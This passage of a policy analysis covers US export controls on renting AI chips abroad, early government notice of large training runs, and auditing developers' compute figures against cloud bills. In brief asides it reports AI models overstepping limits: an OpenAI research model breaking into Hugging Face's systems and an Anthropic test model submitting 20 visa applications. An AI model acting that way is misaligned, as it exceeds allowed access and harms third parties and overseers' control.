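The Export Administration Regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer when a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning others. A seller therefore gains no protection by refusing to ask who will use the chips.

BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau owns a stake in them or controls them, even through other companies. This duty is broader than the licence requirement. If a Singaporean company has a Chinese investor with a 20 percent stake, the provider should find out about the investor, but the company may still not need a licence, because neither it nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A bank applying the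 usual 25 percent ownership test might not record that investor.

At the time of sale, a new data center may have no Chinese tenants, or no tenants at all, so BIS applies the requirement to later changes of use. If the data center's owner begins to supply a Chinese company with more than the threshold amount, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The provider has to repeat its checks when a customer expands its contract or gets a new owner, because a check made when the account opened would miss these changes.

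The rule still applies to American chips built into a foreign-made product, such as a server. US export regulations normally don't cover a foreign-made product if its share of American content is small enough, but BIS has removed that exception for cases in which someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

Data centers that supplied such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat gives BIS some power over chips that left the United States years ago, because few operators can do without the next generation of Nvidia hardware.

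Providers do not need a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS does not consider these a comparable threat to national security. The exemption requires the provider to know what the customer does with the chips, a problem that the TPP threshold avoids. Recommender systems also need training, so a classifier that only separates training from running a model is not enough to establish whether the exemption applies. A large Chinese technology company may have both a recommender system and a language model, and could move chips from the first to the second after the provider has accepted its declaration.

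BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The requirement lets officials examine a data center before the chips arrive, whatever its operator says about future tenants.

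### Why the rule controls the chips and not the service

The licence requirement applies when a chip is moved or when its use or user changes. Renting a chip to a Chinese developer matters because the rental is a use of the chip. BIS has not declared that renting out a computer is an export, and Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

Under the regulations, a transfer within a foreign country can occur without anyone moving the hardware. If a Malaysian operator stops using 1,000 H100s for a local bank and rents them to a company whose owners are in Shanghai, the chips' end use and end user have changed, so BIS can treat the new rental contract as a transfer.

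This approach works less well for past transactions. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data center deployments significant but contestable. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion can argue that it rented out its chips lawfully and transferred nothing.

The approach also seems to leave out data centers in the United States. A chip shipped from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia never leaves the country, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centers. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. American providers still have no general duty to verify foreign customers.

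| How a Chinese company gets computing | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys advanced chips for use in China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Buys them through a subsidiary elsewhere | Licence needed since 2023 | Licence needed |
| Rents them in a third country from a company without a Chinese parent | No licence | Licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |
| Rents them in the United States | No licence | Apparently still no licence |

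### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Congress could close the American gap by giving BIS power over rented compute. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 after arguing that existing controls on physical exports did not cover the cloud. The bill would add remote access to the activities the Commerce Department may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS could then require a licence when a foreign customer uses a controlled chip over a network, without having to show that the chip was exported or transferred.

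Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill would settle the legal argument about old chips and could apply to data centers in Virginia as well as Johor, but it would not help providers find out who owns their customers.

Senate bills address other parts of the problem. According to Associated Press, they would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. In late November the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were on course to become part of the year-end defense legislation. Tracking chips would help against smuggling, where customer records are of little use, but it would not identify who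 is logged in to them.

### Finding the ultimate parent

The November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, which ordinary customer records often don't show. A company registry normally shows where a company is registered, which may be somewhere else. Alibaba's parent company, for instance, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. To apply BIS's test to an Alibaba subsidiary, a provider would have to look beyond the registration papers and find out where the parent's managers actually work. This is easy for a famous company but harder for a small private one with no website.

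The test may be hard to apply even to honest customers. A Singaporean company wholly owned by a Chinese citizen living in Shanghai may have no Chinese parent company, so a provider would have to ask where its real headquarters are. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Malaysian shareholder might have no obvious ultimate parent.

Dishonest customers can buy a company that hides its owner. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy this is in *Global Shell Games* (2012). International standards require the firms that set up companies for others to identify the real owner. Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, asking for help forming a company. They varied the messages at random, so some seemed to come from low-risk customers and others from people who might be corrupt officials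 or financiers of terrorism.

Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering them extra money to ignore the rules made them less likely to comply.

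A customer needs only one careless firm. If each firm that replies has a 48 percent chance of being careless, independently of the others, someone who gets five replies has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one:

**1 − 0.52^5 ≈ 0.96**

The experiment is old, and several countries have tightened their rules since. It also tested the sale of shell companies, which cost a few thousand dollars at most, whereas a contract for 758 H100s costs about $16.6 million a year at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. A provider has good reason to ask how a new company without staff or revenue will pay such a bill. A shell company can therefore hide its owner's name more easily than the source of its funds, so I expect the provider's finance department to be a better safeguard than its registration form.

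Official registers are of limited use to a provider trying to identify a customer's owners. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its national register. In November 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down the requirement that member states open their ownership registers to the general public. A Malaysian data center operator checking a Delaware or Luxembourg company may therefore have to rely on the customer's own documents, supported by bank references and commercial databases.

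Resellers can obscure who is using the chips. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 2,000 H100s to a Singaporean reseller, which rents 900 of them to a Thai company working for a developer in Beijing. BIS's rule covers this arrangement because it applies to indirect access, but the data center has a contract only with the reseller. It could require resellers to name their users and to impose the same requirement on any customer that resells access, and it could compare those names with the accounts that log in. If the Thai company lies, the data center may still not learn enough to count as knowing about the Beijing developer, and so will have broken no rule.

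A Chinese developer can also openly stay below the threshold at each site, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,000 chips. Chips spread across separate sites are poorly suited to an ordinary training run, but they are good enough for running a model or generating attempts in reinforcement learning. No operator would see the total, and each could truthfully report that it needed no licence. BIS could add the contracts together only if operators also reported customers below the threshold.

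### Early effects and objections

Some companies reacted before the rule came out. On 12 November, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad*, 2026). One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering doing so in Southeast Asia. Companies gain little by signing contracts early, because the 90-day deadline also applies to existing customers.

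Suppliers and lenders then pulled back. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there not to expect servers already on order. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. This figure is separate from the $11 billion in the trade data, which covers servers that crossed borders.

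These reports show that the industry took the rule seriously, but they provide little evidence about customer identification. The new licences for the five countries, the Megaspeed listing and the scandal at Nvidia all came within about two weeks, and any of them could have made a bank nervous. A supplier that stops all shipments to Malaysia doesn't have to tell its customers apart, but it also cuts off Malaysian companies with no Chinese connection.

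BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS must still interpret terms such as "linked data centers" and decide which licences to grant. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step.

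Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the country did not want companies to use it to get around American controls. Malaysia's trade ministry made a similar statement and added that the country welcomed investment in data centers. Both governments have reason to cooperate, because BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Their help matters because local officials can inspect a data center or demand a company's ownership papers far more easily than an American agency can.

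Chinese developers may adapt by training their models at home and running them overseas, a shift SemiAnalysis considers possible, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If a developer rents the overseas chips itself, those chips count toward the same threshold. If it publishes the model's weights and a Malaysian company runs the model for its own customers, the rule probably does not apply, because the company using the chips is Malaysian.

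## Early notice to governments of large training runs

A regulator that wants early notice of a training run cares more about dates than about who owns the customer, which is what export-control officials mainly want to know. If a developer starts training in March and releases the model in July, a notice in March gives the regulator four months to prepare, and one in late June gives it a few days. Developers already have to tell governments some things about their models, but mostly late in the process. A cloud provider may know of a large run months before it starts, because it has to set aside the machines.

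### What a regulator could do with the time

The most obvious use of early notice is to prepare to test a model before its release. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to certain "covered frontier models" for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the same order, the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Thirty days is short if the testers must first negotiate access, find colleagues with security clearances and set up protected computers. With earlier notice, they could make these preparations while the model is still training.

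For this purpose the agency needs to know the developer's name and when there will be something to test. It can't work out the date from a FLOP total alone. If it also knows how many chips the developer is using, it can estimate when training will end, but it would still have to ask how long the later stages and the developer's own tests will take.

A regulator could also ask about safeguards, such as how the developer protects the model's weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It should ask early, because a thief can steal a half-finished model and a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role, according to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). A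 regulator can send questions once it has the developer's name, and the compute total shows whether the developer is above a legal threshold, but the regulator needs legal power to get answers. The European Union's AI Office has had that power since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

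To prepare its defences, a hospital needs to know which attacks a new model makes easier, and someone has to test the model to find out. The customer's name and the size of the training run, such as 10^26 operations, are of little use for this. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Early notice of a run helps with defences only if it leads to this kind of access sooner.

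Staff planning needs the least information. An agency that knows the size and likely end date of each large run can work out when it will need testers, even without the developers' names.

### Four moments for a report

A provider could report a run when the customer reserves the capacity, when training starts, when the customer's cumulative use crosses a threshold, or when the run ends. In the earlier example, 50,000 H100s need 58 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, or about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. Suppose the customer signed its contract 90 days before training started.

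| Moment of the report | Day of the run | Days of training left | What the provider knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer reserves capacity | −90 | 148 until the end, including the wait | Chips and length of contract |
| Training starts | 0 | 58 | Chips in use and, if the customer declares it, the planned total |
| Use crosses 10^25 FLOP | 6 | 52 | Use so far |
| Use crosses 10^26 FLOP | 58 | 0 | Use so far |
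| Run ends | 58 | 0 | Total use |

A threshold of 10^26 therefore gives no warning at all of a run of exactly that size, because the customer crosses it on the last day. If the provider then has two weeks to file its report, the government hears of the run on day 72. Larger runs leave more time:

**days of notice = length of run × (1 − threshold ÷ total FLOP)**

A run of 2 × 10^26 on the same chips lasts 117 days, and the provider reports it halfway through. A customer using ten times as many chips to reach 10^27 in 58 days crosses 10^26 on day 6. A lower threshold would also make reports arrive earlier, but there would be many more of them.

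A provider counts all the computation on an account, so the date is less reliable. A customer that used 0.3 × 10^26 operations on experiments before the main run would cross 10^26 on day 41.

Reporting a reservation when it is made gives governments by far the longest notice, but the customer may still cancel, resell the chips or use them to run a finished model. The total reserved also doesn't show how large any single run will be. Someone who reserves 50,000 H100s for a year could complete six runs of 10^26 operations or one much larger run. Egan and Heim expect many contracts to specify the total amount of compute, but customers can buy more later, so they want providers to keep monitoring use and to begin identity checks before a customer reaches the threshold. A provider could also report early by adding the capacity still under contract to the customer's past use and reporting as soon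 as the sum exceeds the threshold, which in the example above would be the day the customer signs.

The developer can easily report when training starts, but the provider has to infer it from how the machines behave. A report at the end of training gives the most accurate total for the compute used. It may still leave time for tests, since developers usually spend weeks or months refining and checking a model before release. However, it comes too late for the government to question how the developer protects the weights during training.

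### What developers must already report

Among the main European and American rules, only the EU's requires notice of a model because of the computing that went into it.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer provides | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice that a model meets or will meet the threshold | Two weeks |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Public report on a new model | By release |
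| | | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Public report on a new model | Before release |
| | | Report of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| US federal framework (voluntary) | Unpublished | Access to the model | 30 days before deployment |

The EU's two-week notification period begins when the developer meets the threshold or learns that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says developers should estimate the total computing before they start pre-training, the first large stage of training, because by then they have already planned and allocated it. A developer that learns from its estimate, the day before the 58-day run starts, that it will meet the threshold must notify the Commission by about day 13, with 45 days still to go. If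 the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring how much computing it uses in case it crosses later.

The notice contains little information. The guidelines ask in particular for the amount of computing, to two significant figures, and how the developer estimated it. A developer that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk should add actual or expected benchmark results, from which the Commission would learn much more. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can fine it and classify the model as posing systemic risk anyway, but only once it knows that the model exists. The duty applies to companies that put a model on the EU market. Andrš thinks models used only within a company may still fall under the act, but this is less settled than for models on sale.

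California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require notice that training has begun. But both require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries could reveal a model before its release, though only after the developer has begun to use it.

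New York comes closest to early notice by requiring large developers to file an ownership statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. It must renew the statement every two years or when its ownership changes, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Because the statement covers the company rather than each training run, a developer starting its fifth frontier model may have nothing new to file. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

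In the United States, developers have no general federal duty to report training runs. Executive Order 14110 created such a duty, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports on any such run that an American developer planned within the next six months. That would have given the government more notice than the EU's rules do, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS finished the rule.

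The president's executive order disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders can't tell which models it covers.

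One federal demand is mandatory, at least in name. In October 2026, a White House task force told AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The task force named no penalty for noncompliance, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Developers report incidents after they happen, so this demand doesn't give the government notice of a training run either.

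### What reports from providers would add

Provider reports could reveal developers that no regulator has heard of. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $175 million. A start-up could pay for it with investors' money and have no revenue, so it would escape the duties that California and New York reserve for large developers. It would still have to publish a report on its model at release, but the two states might not know about the company until then.

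Completely unknown developers are probably rare at this scale, because it is hard to raise $175 million and hire a frontier research team without anyone noticing. They are more likely near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where a run costs about $17.5 million at the same price per FLOP, which many companies could afford.

Provider reports could also expose developers that ought to report and don't. Heim and colleagues argue that governments rely too much on what AI companies report about themselves, since the companies have growing reasons to obscure their results and regulators lack practical tools such as spot checks. An official could check the providers' lists of large customers for companies that had sent no notice. Some would have a good explanation, such as only running a model rather than training one, or having no plans to offer one in Europe. The official would still have to ask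 for that explanation, but the lists would show which companies to contact.

This comparison fails when a developer trains on its own chips or rents them from a provider outside the regulator's reach. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool. An employee can use it to reveal such a run, but the office can't count on anyone coming forward.

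For the few companies that everyone already watches, the main benefit of provider reports would be earlier notice of training runs. In the United States, the government could learn of a run several months sooner, since developers don't have to give notice before they start. The gain would be smaller in the EU. A regulator with the necessary powers could also get this information by asking the companies directly, which is cheaper than a reporting system for the whole cloud industry.

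### Whether training compute still predicts capability

All of this assumes that a large training run is a sign of a capable model. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It uses the measure anyway because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers can estimate it fairly easily.

The main problem is that developers learn to do more with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose that this pace continued for the 38 months from October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 set its threshold, to December 2026. The computing needed to match a 10^26 model of 2023 would then be:

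**10^26 ÷ 2^(38/8) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP**

That is below even the EU's threshold. But it may be wrong to assume a steady rate. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested the period's main innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier estimate. Most of the difference came from improvements that help more as computing grows, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. If they are right, a fixed threshold goes out of date more slowly than the simple calculation implies, because a developer well below it benefits less from these improvements.

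Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between total training compute and capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated from the published model size and amount of data. It then used reinforcement learning to turn the base version of V3 into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, some 5 percent of what V3 had needed. V3 had scored 39 percent on a competition mathematics exam, and R1 scored 80 percent. The total FLOP reported for the two models would have been nearly the same. Reinforcement learning can take a much larger share of compute, and developers may now use far more for it, but a reported total still wouldn't show how they divided compute between the stages of training.

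Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, can hide the source of an ability. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output scored 73 percent on the same exam, while a model of that size that the company trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47 percent. A provider that rented out the machines for the distilled model would see a small job. The computing that produced the stronger model might be on another company's bill, in another country.

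An official who ranked frontier models by training compute could also misjudge which is more capable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5, the more capable model, with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it put more of its effort into the later stages of training.

Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which developers to question, since the companies with the largest runs usually have the strongest models. But it is a poor guide to what any one model can do. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and it can also change the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change it, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that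 the Commission had made no commitment.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would keep the number of reportable models steadier than a fixed one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Its median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest run is only 14 to 16 new models a year. The disadvantage of a relative threshold is that it rises as the largest run grows, so a model could be as capable as one that caused alarm two years earlier and still go unreported.

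*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This information could help a government judge how quickly a developer is improving its methods, which a cloud bill doesn't show.

### Why more reports can tell a government less

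When companies have to report too much, a government can receive millions of reports, as happens in banking. In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN received 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions from banks and other businesses.

Investigators follow up on only a small share of the suspicious activity reports that banks file. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They had filed more than 640,000 reports in a year, and law enforcement asked follow-up questions about a median of 4 percent. Europol found in 2017 that EU authorities investigated about 10 percent further. The American figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. In a 2020 study by the Government Accountability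 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, about 72 percent of staff at six law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations. Many reports are useful only later, when investigators already have a suspect.

The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007) how additional reports can make a reporting system less informative. In his model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and sees signs of money laundering, but is never certain. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government mostly learns only whether the bank reported a transaction. The government fines the bank if it didn't report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. The government can't establish afterwards how suspicious the transaction looked at the time, so the bank can't defend itself by showing that its judgement was sensible.

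As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions it considers less and less suspicious. Reporting every transaction gives the government no more guidance than reporting none. Takáts found the American record consistent with this, since banks filed more reports as penalties grew, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, to give banks a reason not to file weak ones.

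The same could happen with cloud providers. Suppose 500 customers rent enough chips for a frontier run and 10 of them are training one. A careful provider recognizes all 10 and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others, so the government receives about 25 reports. If it can investigate 25 cases, it finds all 10 runs. Suppose instead heavy fines lead the provider to flag 20 percent of the others. The government then receives 108 reports, and if it investigates 25 of them at random, it finds two or three runs.

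But officials could start with the largest training runs, because a report can include the number of chips, the dates and the estimated FLOP. Bank transfers rarely come with such a good measure of importance, so Takáts's problem is less serious for compute. His argument applies more strongly to the "high-risk" profiles in Egan and Heim's scheme, where a provider would have to judge how strong a customer's ties to a foreign country are. A provider that faced a large fine for missing such a customer would probably report every doubtful one.

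A fixed compute threshold avoids that judgement, but one set too low can still produce too many reports. For this reason, Egan and Heim rejected a threshold that would cover every AI model.

### The staff an agency would need

Receiving the reports would cost relatively little. If providers reported only runs near the frontier, a small team could compare the reports with developers' notices and call the companies. FinCEN, by contrast, receives 4.6 million suspicious activity reports a year. The 2024 federal budget gave it $229 million, including money for 350 staff, according to Egan and Heim. That works out to about 13,000 reports for each employee, far too many for the staff to read them all.

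Testing takes many more people for each model. If five testers spend eight weeks on each model and each works 45 weeks a year, 15 models a year would require about 13 testers, and 60 would require about 53. These figures don't include the engineers who check compute estimates, the lawyers who draft demands for information or the investigators who trace a company's owners. The calculation also spreads the models evenly over the year, whereas competitors often release theirs within weeks of one another.

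The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to Stan. On the same assumptions, they could test about 40 models a year if they did nothing else, so the "tens of models" that Bertuzzi mentions could take up most or all of their capacity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that this unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff between them, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

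New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its ownership statements. A similar charge could pay for testers, but an agency would also have to compete for them with the companies whose models they would test. Hiring testers and clearing them for secret work takes months, so an agency that starts hiring only after the first report of a 58-day run will be too late to test that model.

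## Checking developers' compute figures against provider records

Developers calculate their own training compute, and the result determines which duties they have. In the EU, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could try to avoid these duties by reporting 0.9 × 10^25. The regulator can check the company's arithmetic, but it has to trust the reported chip-hours unless it has another source, such as the cloud provider's bills.

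### How developers count under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters (its internal numbers). It also covers generating synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computing for all 100. If it builds a new model from the parameters of an older one, it also counts the computing that went into the older one.

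Developers do not have to count safety tests and other evaluations, or experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. They can also leave out the training of reward models, which score another model's answers, and of the larger "parent" model in distillation. The Commission's list also excludes recomputation, in which chips calculate intermediate results a second time because storing them would take too much memory.

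A developer can estimate the total from its hardware, with the formula given earlier, or from the design of the model. For many large language models, the second method comes down to:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), counts only the parameters used.

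The Commission accepts any method if the developer judges the estimate to be accurate within 30 percent. Developers have to document their assumptions. Every operation counts the same, whatever the number format.

### Where an honest developer has room

If a developer reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 30 percent higher, it has reached the EU threshold of 10^25. The Commission asks for the developer's best judgement, so deliberately choosing the lowest defensible number would break the rules, but an official would find that hard to prove.

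The exclusions allow a larger gap between a developer's figure and the provider's records than the margin does. Suppose a team abandons a large run after a month and starts again with better settings. The month's compute counts if the team continued training the half-trained model, but not if it used only the lessons from the abandoned run. Only the developer's internal files show which happened.

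*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), published five months before the guidelines, warned that developers could use such exclusions to keep much of their work out of the count. It objected in particular to leaving out recomputation and discarded branches of a project, and wanted regulators to count the teacher models used in distillation. The Commission nevertheless excluded recomputation and the training of the teacher. The paper also called for itemized accounts, which would make comparison with cloud records much easier because an official could match each item to particular machines and dates.

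Developers also make honest mistakes. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job on 288 chips for which the training software, Megatron-LM, reported 54 percent utilization, while a hardware-based measure gave 26 percent. The software's formula ignored a step that compressed the data inside the model. Correcting the formula lowered the software's figure to 18 percent, which means it had counted almost three times as many operations as it should have. A second mistake in the same study also inflated the count. An official who finds that two records disagree should look for an error of this kind before suspecting fraud.

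### Comparing the two records

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^26 in California and New York. Assume for simplicity that both states count compute the way the EU does.

The official first needs the names of every company that might have rented chips for the project, including subsidiaries and contractors. Sending these names to the providers is safer than asking the developer for a list of its accounts, because a developer with something to hide would leave out the relevant account.

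The official then has to gather records from every provider, but may not have the power to do so. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets the regulator demand customer data from cloud providers, and about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof. This would help a developer that wants to clear its name, but a dishonest one could leave out a provider's records.

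In this example the official obtains all three and converts the chip-hours, assuming H100s at 40 percent utilization:

| Provider | Chip-hours billed | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 million | 1.42 × 10^26 |
| B | 50 million | 0.71 × 10^26 |
| C | 26 million | 0.37 × 10^26 |
| Total | 176 million | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The total depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Language-model training usually reaches 20 to 60 percent, according to Erben and colleagues, which would put the total between 1.3 and 3.8 × 10^26 operations. Measurements from the chips narrow the range, but they include recomputation, which the official would have to subtract. Repeating the entire forward pass adds about a third to the work of training.

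The providers billed for nearly three times as much compute as the developer reported, so the official asks what the rest was for. The developer gives the breakdown in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows another breakdown that would produce the same bills.

| Use (in 10^26 FLOP) | Developer's account | Another possibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Answering users' questions | 0.9 | 0.5 |
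| Failed experiments | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safety tests | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the official subtracts the other uses the developer reported, exactly 0.9 × 10^26 remains, but this proves nothing because the developer supplied those figures.

### Why chip-hours cannot expose an understatement

The bills show that the training run used no more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations. A reported figure of 0.9 × 10^26 is consistent with that, as is any other figure below the limit. Chip-hours alone can disprove a developer's figure only if it exceeds the amount of computing the developer rented.

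Provider records are more useful for clearing a developer than for showing that one of its models crossed the threshold. If the three providers had billed 60 million chip-hours at a measured utilization of 40 percent, the total would be about 0.85 × 10^26 operations, and no model could have exceeded the threshold, however the developer divided the compute. The official would still have to be sure that the developer used no fourth provider and had no chips of its own.

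To catch an understatement, the provider has to use workload classification to separate jobs by type. Suppose a developer reports 0.9 × 10^26 operations for a training job, and Provider A can show that all of its 100 million chip-hours went to that job. At 40 percent utilization, the job used 1.42 × 10^26 operations, well above the 1.17 × 10^26 that a 30 percent error in the report would allow. The developer might reply that its chips ran at only 25 percent utilization, which is low but within the usual range and would bring the job down to 0.9 × 10^26. The provider would need utilization measurements to rule that out.

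Even a perfect classifier would not give the official the legal total, because the EU's categories don't follow the line between training and running a model:

| Activity | How it looks to the provider | Does it count in the EU? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Training | Yes |
| Making private synthetic data | Running a model | Yes |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Training | No |
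| Training a reward model | Training | No |
| Safety tests | Running a model | No |
| Answering users' questions | Running a model | No |

A developer that used 1.42 × 10^26 operations to train a model could falsely say that a third of them belonged to a failed experiment. One remedy would be to have developers label each large job when it starts with the model it belongs to, and leave a copy of the label with the provider. A developer could still call a run a failure afterwards, but it would have to explain why it had labeled the run with the finished model's name.

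### What tax offices have learned from third-party records

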